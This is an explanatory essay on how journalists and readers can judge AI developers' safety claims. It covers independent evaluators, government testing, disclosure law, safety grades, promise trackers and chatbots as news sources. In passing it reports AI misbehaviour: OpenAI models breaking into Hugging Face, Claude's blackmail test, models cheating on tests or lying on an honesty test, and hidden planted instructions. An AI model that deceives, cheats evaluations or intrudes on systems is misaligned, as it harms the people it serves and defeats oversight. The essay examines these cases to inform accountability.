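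A reporter can safely write that METR, an independent group with unusual access, estimated in its November assessment that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and can add that the company withheld much of the evidence. She shouldn't write that METR has proved the doubling, or that it has judged Anthropic's models safe, which the assessment didn't try to determine.

### Can evaluators criticize the companies that let them in?

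METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. Donors fund it, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. But developers give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for this work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that such access "comes at a cost".

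After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. They had planned a two-day visit but needed six days over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data and OpenAI didn't supply a fuller set of transcripts until the last visit. They changed the report's emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that some of their choices were influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents.

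An audit becomes less informative if the evaluator softens its results even slightly. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier audit example reports one in three failures as passes to keep its access. Unsafe firms then pass 53% of the time instead of 30%, and safe firms 93% instead of 90%. A reader who was 50% confident that a firm was safe would become 64% confident after a pass, instead of 75%.

METR criticized Anthropic in May and received deeper access in the autumn. That is somewhat reassuring, but we wouldn't necessarily hear about an evaluator that lost its access after a harsh report. Anthropic's policy says that reviewers of its Risk Reports should have no financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue or reputation, but Anthropic still chooses the reviewers.

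A company can give some outside evaluators more freedom to publish than others. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval and publicly challenge its redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is on a lower tier and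 needs approval to publish. A reporter who reads that "independent experts reviewed" a model should ask whether the company could have stopped them from reporting a bad result.

A voluntary agreement signed at the White House on 29 September leaves open who can check safety claims before they reach the public. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that each company would work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended" and reports to a committee of the company's board. A filter designed to stop nine attacks in ten would pass such an audit if it stopped nine in ten, even if that rate were too low to be safe. The agreement names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US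 AI accord* noted, and none of its four layers of oversight requires a company to publish anything.

One remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Auditors hired by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central fund and whose readings inspectors sometimes rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI audit is harder to recheck than a smokestack reading, but developers could pay into a similar fund.

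### Governments that test in secret

A government can test models without relying on donors, and it may have enough power to insist on access. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own results on Claude Mythos, which reporters could compare with Anthropic's announcement. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give CAISI new models before release, then removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

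That order asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The framework for these reviews remains confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but a company whose model had done badly could have said the same.

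The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records on the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. On 30 October the government told it that all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from release. They included a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the two sides had reached an agreement over the request in September.

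The White House argues that national-security tests may contain classified information. This is a good reason to withhold the tests, because publishing questions that test whether a model can help build a weapon would help anyone who wanted to build one, and would help developers train models to pass. But it is a poor reason to hide which abilities trigger a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export controls have long stated publicly how strong encryption or how powerful a computer must be to need a licence, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. A White House spokesperson gave a broader defence, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*: "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them".

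Secrecy also makes penalties hard to interpret. An export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days in the summer. Without a published standard, readers couldn't tell how much the order reflected a danger in those models and how much the administration's quarrel with the company. Until the framework is public, reporters who are told that the government reviewed a model can conclude only that the company handed it over.

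### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53 gives reporters something more definite to check. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. Anyone can check on release day whether the summary exists. If it doesn't, a reporter can write about a breach of a written rule, which is the closest AI equivalent to the violations in Johnson's study. But the law doesn't require an outside evaluation, so a developer can comply by disclosing that it had none.

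The public learns much less about accidents. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary, from which a customer may learn that incidents are becoming more common but not which developer had them.

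The law may also face a federal challenge. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) listed SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the order could affect, though the order named only Colorado's.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to give the AI Office a detailed safety report before they release one of the most capable models. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

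Unlike METR, the AI Office has a legal right to demand documents and evaluate a model, backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This best addresses the worry about access, because a developer can't shut out a regulator for writing a harsh report. But the office must protect trade secrets, so reporters may hear little unless it opens a case. They can write that a developer had to submit a safety report, but they can't infer from the office's silence that the report was good.

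### When a false statement can cost billions

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1. If the filing contains an important falsehood, or leaves out something needed to make it accurate, investors who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sells $10 billion of shares and a false statement accounts for a tenth of the price, it could owe investors about $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

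Securities law protects investors, so it mainly discourages false statements that raise the share price. A company's specific admission about something that has already happened deserves more attention than the usual list of possible dangers, which carries little legal risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't verify the facts in a filing, but the banks that sell the shares have reason to check them because they can be sued too.

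Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold, which covers expected as well as observed acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

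These two readings are closer than they seem. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR estimated that progress is running at 1.9 times the earlier pace. If that is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. That is just short of doubling, and the true figure could be well above or below 2. METR also used a different baseline from the one in the policy. A headline saying that Anthropic had told investors its current AI was doubling the speed of research would therefore be wrong.

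The distinction between what a company has observed and what it expects also matters in court. American courts generally treat an expectation as an opinion, which isn't legally false just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors who sued would have to show that the company didn't believe it, or that the company misled them about its basis by leaving out facts. A reporter can reasonably conclude that Anthropic believed this statement enough to defend it before a judge, but not that the forecast is right.

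### What staff can safely reveal

SB 53 protects AI developers' employees from retaliation for reporting a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified. Other employees in California have general protection when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

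SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to reporters. The EU's whistleblower directive can also protect someone who speaks to the press, for instance if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. In the United States, the SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million, but only if the company has broken securities law.

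Anthropic has promised its staff that they can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and that any agreement not to criticize the company won't stop them from raising safety concerns or revealing that the agreement exists. These promises would rule out the worst features of OpenAI's old exit agreements, but they are company policy, which Anthropic can change.

Legal protection is therefore strongest for disclosures that the public may never see. Reporters can still use it by asking whether a source has also complained to a regulator. Deliberately lying to a federal agency is a crime, so a source who has filed a complaint with one has taken a risk that someone who only talks to a newspaper hasn't. A complaint doesn't prove the claim, since an honest person can be mistaken. Many honest people will also be too frightened to file one.

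### Does an audit matter if hardly anyone reads it?

Anthropic's August Risk Report is 186 pages long. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for it and thought the company had disclosed a good deal it didn't have to, some of it alarming. Very few other people will read it. If outside evaluators add another long document to each report, the public may be no better informed.

Coverage of METR's assessment suggests that short news reports can convey an audit fairly well. The Associated Press story that KSL carried gave the main estimate, explained who funds METR, and told readers about the redactions and the understated Risk Report. It left out the range of 1.3 to 3, which Infobae included. METR's central finding fits in one sentence, which must have helped. A verdict such as "the conclusion is right but the evidence for it is poor" is much harder to shorten.

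An audit can also change a company's conduct without a large audience, as long as someone with power over the company reads it. Anthropic gives its unredacted Risk Reports to its board and most of its staff. A regulator or a large investor can also act on a finding that no newspaper covers. Prior made the same argument about politicians.

Under the February version of Anthropic's policy, once the company decides that its models have reached the acceleration threshold, it must obtain a full outside review of any Risk Report it has redacted so heavily that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewer sees almost everything and has about 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. This check is weakened because Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether a report is that heavily redacted. A reporter who doesn't have time to read 186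 pages can at least ask what they decided and why.

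## Which formats help people judge with little time?

A 186-page risk report can't help a busy reader until somebody condenses it into something she can take in within a minute. Several groups have tried to do this, with formats ranging from letter grades to panels of randomly chosen citizens. Hardly anybody has tested these formats on AI safety claims, so much of the evidence comes from other subjects, such as restaurant kitchens and ballot measures.

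### Letter grades for developers

The best-known grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit publishes twice a year. For the July edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six. The table shows the overall grades and those for two of the domains. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

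| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

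Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts graded each domain, two of them could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by each raising one grade from C to C+.

A bigger problem is that the institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are truthful. A careless company that publishes convincing documents could therefore outscore a careful one that publishes little. The Future of Life Institute also advocates for AI regulation and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for it in February. Experts set the grades, but the institute chose the indicators. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence that the institute lists among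 its projects.

The index compares companies, which readers seldom see elsewhere. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) all named Anthropic as the top scorer, but left the comparison out of their headlines. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned that the industry did badly, which most people already believed.

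An overall grade can also hide something readers care about. Krishan (2026) pointed out in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, faced questions about whether its technology had helped to target an Iranian school where a missile strike killed about 120 girls. Its chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of the six domains, so with equal weights it would account for less than 2% of the overall score.

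Other scorecards rely less on judgement. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), two people separately scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and agreed 89.4% of the time. But scorers can agree even when the indicators are poor. EleutherAI, a research group, objected that the index had given GPT-4 48% when OpenAI had revealed nothing significant about how it made the model. The average score fell from 58 to 40 between 2024 and 2025, but the criteria also changed, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

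Testing models directly avoids rewarding companies for paperwork. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, which the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests designed to tempt it, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the best at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers. A single grade for Google couldn't convey both results, and the tests don't measure whether a company keeps its promises.

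### What restaurant grades achieved

Restaurants have used grades for longer. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, found that inspection scores then rose by about 5%. Revenue had not responded to inspection scores before, but once grades were displayed, restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B. The paper also concluded that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

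That last finding became famous. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that people cited the finding in 61% of the debates it identified about adopting grades. But with more data, the effect disappeared. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history a few years before the grades were introduced, so illness was already falling. The original method found the same "effect" in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

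Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that Los Angeles had still improved relative to central and northern California. They suggested that its grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought it implausible that the benefit had reached ten counties at full strength within three months. Handan-Nader and Ho have the better case, especially since the main source of the outbreak seems to have been one large egg ranch, and egg producers had tightened their controls. Nobody in this dispute re-examined the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

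The results from New York City are more encouraging. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city began grading restaurants. But this is also a comparison between places, so a local outbreak could distort it in the same way.

So grades can change what customers buy and what inspectors record without necessarily making anybody healthier. The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. Leslie himself warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that health insurers might pursue a good grade even where the criteria didn't suit them. AI developers could also pursue good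 grades on criteria that don't suit them.

Restaurant grades also have advantages that AI grades lack. Inspectors can enter the kitchen, and diners see the grade at the door and bear the risk of getting sick themselves. The AI Safety Index is a long PDF about dangers that fall mostly on people other than the reader. Putting AI grades where people choose a product would help a little. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2020) found that consumers responded to hygiene scores posted online, and responded more when a prominent alert accompanied them. Letting AI companies decide whether to post their grades would probably not work. When Maricopa County in Arizona made grades voluntary, restaurants agreed to post them after only 58% of inspections (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016, *Incomplete Disclosure*).

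### Trackers of broken promises

Because a promise has a date and a text, a tracker can set it beside what the company did later, without giving a grade. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a tracker called Watchtower, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes its recent cases. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. One week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI defended the release by saying the rule didn't apply to a model made for coding.

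A reader can understand that case in fifteen seconds and decide whether she accepts the excuse. It would make a good alarm by Zaller's burglar alarm standard, because anyone can check the documents and a false alarm is unlikely. Other cases take more expertise to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking, which in Gallagher's reading should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its users' intentions. OpenAI said its policy was ambiguous and required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside commentators disagreed, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before release.

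Reporters can do this work without a tracker. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) compared Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (a document similar to a system card) with promises Google had made to governments, including at summits in 2023 and 2024. Reporters who knew what Google had signed could make this comparison without a leak.

Percentages are easier to misread. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits eight promises from 2023 into 30 items and checks 16 companies against them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company by the end of 2024, so a headline saying that AI companies had broken half their promises would be wrong. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their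 models from theft, but companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements.

Counting violations also penalizes companies that promise more. Suppose every promise has a 10% chance of being broken. A company with 50 promises will break about five, while an equally reliable company with ten will break about one. A fair tracker would list kept promises too. The count also depends on how a violation is defined. The Midas Project found that most of the 16 companies that made safety promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), but missing one component was enough to count as falling short. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts a warning by Anthropic's chief executive about large-scale destruction with lobbying against the enforcement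 of safety standards in California. Readers may find that hypocritical, but it isn't a broken promise.

Trackers also go out of date. When the Future of Life Institute described two trackers run by a single researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, neither had been updated since September 2025, ten months earlier. A visitor who finds no recent violations on such a page could easily conclude that there haven't been any.

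### Experts on deadline

Reporters told the Reuters Institute that they tend to call the same few people when on deadline. Science media centres try to widen that choice. Britain's opened in 2002 and keeps in touch with thousands of researchers. When a big science story breaks, it emails newsrooms comments from several of these researchers, often within hours. Australia, Germany and other countries have similar centres.

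Emailed expert comments could have improved some of the coverage of Claude's blackmail test, since an expert can explain in one sentence that the model had only two options. But an outside expert has usually read the same system card as the reporter, so she can judge whether the test supports the conclusion, but not whether the company ran it properly or left out a worse result. The comments are also so convenient that twenty newspapers may all use the same three. Critics also worry about industry funding, although the British centre limits how much most donors can give. For AI, the centre would need to state each expert's ties to developers, and reporters would need to print them.

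Nobody seems to have measured whether articles that use these comments leave readers better informed. The main argument for the centres is that they solve a problem reporters say they have.

### Reports by large panels

A panel can also settle in advance what most experts accept. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in summarising the evidence on what AI can do, its risks and its safeguards. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but the experts had the final say over the text. According to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the experts' report makes no specific policy recommendations, which makes it harder to dismiss as campaigning.

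Telling people what experts agree on seems to help modestly. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists believe humans are causing climate change. The message corrected people's ideas of how much scientists agree and slightly increased their own belief in human-caused climate change. There is no comparable figure for AI, because experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. A panel can honestly report that disagreement, but this gives a hurried reader little help.

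These reports are also slow. The 2026 edition came out in February, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so it couldn't help anyone judge either story. It is more useful as background. According to Gallagher, it found that outside checks on whether companies followed their safety policies were still limited. A reporter could add that finding to almost any article about a new safety policy.

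### Video and independent creators

People who avoid newspapers may still watch somebody explain a system card on YouTube. In *The Future of Trustworthy Information*, Angwin asks what journalists could learn from such creators. She cites a 2022 survey in which only 23% of Americans thought national news organisations cared about their audience's interests. Six creators told her they earn trust by stating their credentials in each video, showing their evidence on screen, answering critics in the comments and saying when they aren't sure. One regularly uses phrases such as "based on what we know now".

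Several of these habits would suit coverage of safety claims. A creator could show the page of the system card that explains how the blackmail test restricted the model's choices. Viewers who know the subject could correct her mistakes the same evening.

Angwin's evidence concerns how creators seek trust, not whether they deserve it. She acknowledges that creators often have fewer internal safeguards than newsrooms, where an editor may insist on calling the company before publication. Most of their income comes from sponsorship and sales commissions, so an AI developer could end up paying them. Some creators she met refuse such deals because the deals make audiences suspicious. A viewer with a minute to spare can at least check whether a creator lists sources and says who paid.

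### Ordinary people who have studied the question

In Lupia and McCubbins's model, people believe a speaker only if they think the speaker is knowledgeable and shares their interests. Readers may doubt that an expert shares their interests, or that a neighbour knows enough. Citizens' assemblies are meant to meet both conditions. The organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time to question experts from all sides, and publish the group's conclusions for everyone else.

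Oregon's citizen panel is the most useful version for busy people because its report is only a page long. In 2010, 24 randomly selected voters spent five days studying a ballot measure on longer mandatory sentences and voted 21 to 3 against it. The state printed their findings and arguments in the pamphlet it sends to voters. John Gastil and other researchers found in an experiment that people who read the page became much less likely to support the measure. The measure still passed with about 57% of the vote, perhaps because many voters never read the page.

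An assembly would be well suited to judging how much danger is worth accepting for faster progress. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people in early 2024 to discuss AI policy. But an assembly can't find out whether a filter works, and it depends on whoever selects the witnesses. It also takes weeks or months to arrange, and by then a model may have a successor. A standing panel could avoid part of the delay by writing one page on each major risk report, preferably after hearing from an evaluator who had seen the unredacted version.

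### Asking a chatbot

A growing number of people will ask chatbots for news. About one in ten American adults already does so at least sometimes, according to a survey cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, the researchers gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The four best chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 85% correctly. All six did worst in Hindi. In a smaller test without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

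Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored only 19% to 70% on questions that contained a subtle mistake, and the worst accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Newer models may do better. People often remember safety claims only vaguely, so they may ask questions with such mistakes. Somebody who asks why Anthropic failed METR's audit, when METR set no pass mark, could get a fluent explanation of a failure that never happened.

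Other tests show worse results because they count different kinds of faults. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from four chatbots. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was with sources, which can occur even when the facts are right, for example if an answer credits the wrong newspaper.

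Missing sources are a serious fault in chatbot answers, because readers need to know whether a claim comes from the company or from someone who checked it. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested four chatbots on 140 Canadian news articles with web search switched on. Their answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When the chatbots were asked for sources, the second rate rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude). Users can therefore make a named source much more likely by adding "who says so, and who checked it?" to their question.

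Neither of the 2026 studies set out to test whether chatbots go easier on the companies that made them. Both used a chatbot to help run the test, which shows how hard it is to keep the companies' products out of the judging. Suzgun and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write their questions. It then came first, 0.6 points ahead of Grok 4, but they advise readers not to take that gap seriously. Bridgman and Owen used Claude as their main research tool, though they reviewed its work.

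Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by collecting 50 documented safety failures at each of four developers and asking each developer's chatbot about all 200. Of the 800 answers, 200 would concern the chatbot's own maker. If chatbots left out the main criticism in 20% of those answers and in 10% of the rest, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. Until somebody runs such a test, a user who asks ChatGPT about OpenAI should also ask a competitor's chatbot, though it could be biased the other way.

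### A headline in forty words

Editors could help hurried readers without any new institution. Suppose that a newspaper had covered Claude Mythos in April under the headline "New AI can hack every major operating system". These forty words could have gone underneath:

> Anthropic says its Mythos model found flaws in every major operating system. British government testers found that it beats earlier models at simulated attacks. It remains unclear whether older models would miss the same flaws, but a side-by-side test could settle that.

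This takes about ten seconds to read. Readers learn who made the claim and who checked it, and they can see that the testers checked something slightly different, since attacking a network isn't the same as finding new flaws. The third sentence is the hardest to write because the company's announcement may not mention what is missing. A reporter could find out by asking one independent researcher what else would explain the result. If nobody outside the company has checked a claim, the second sentence should say so. For a claim about internal conduct, the last sentence might be "Only the company's own records could settle it."

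The forty words would probably attract fewer clicks than the original headline if they replaced it, because readers prefer simple headlines. If they ran underneath, they wouldn't have to compete with it, and search engines and news apps often show that line too. Nobody has tested whether people would remember the forty words. News sites already show different headlines to randomly chosen visitors, so an editor could show the forty words to some visitors, chosen at random, and not to others, then ask both groups the next day who had made the claim and whether anyone had checked it.
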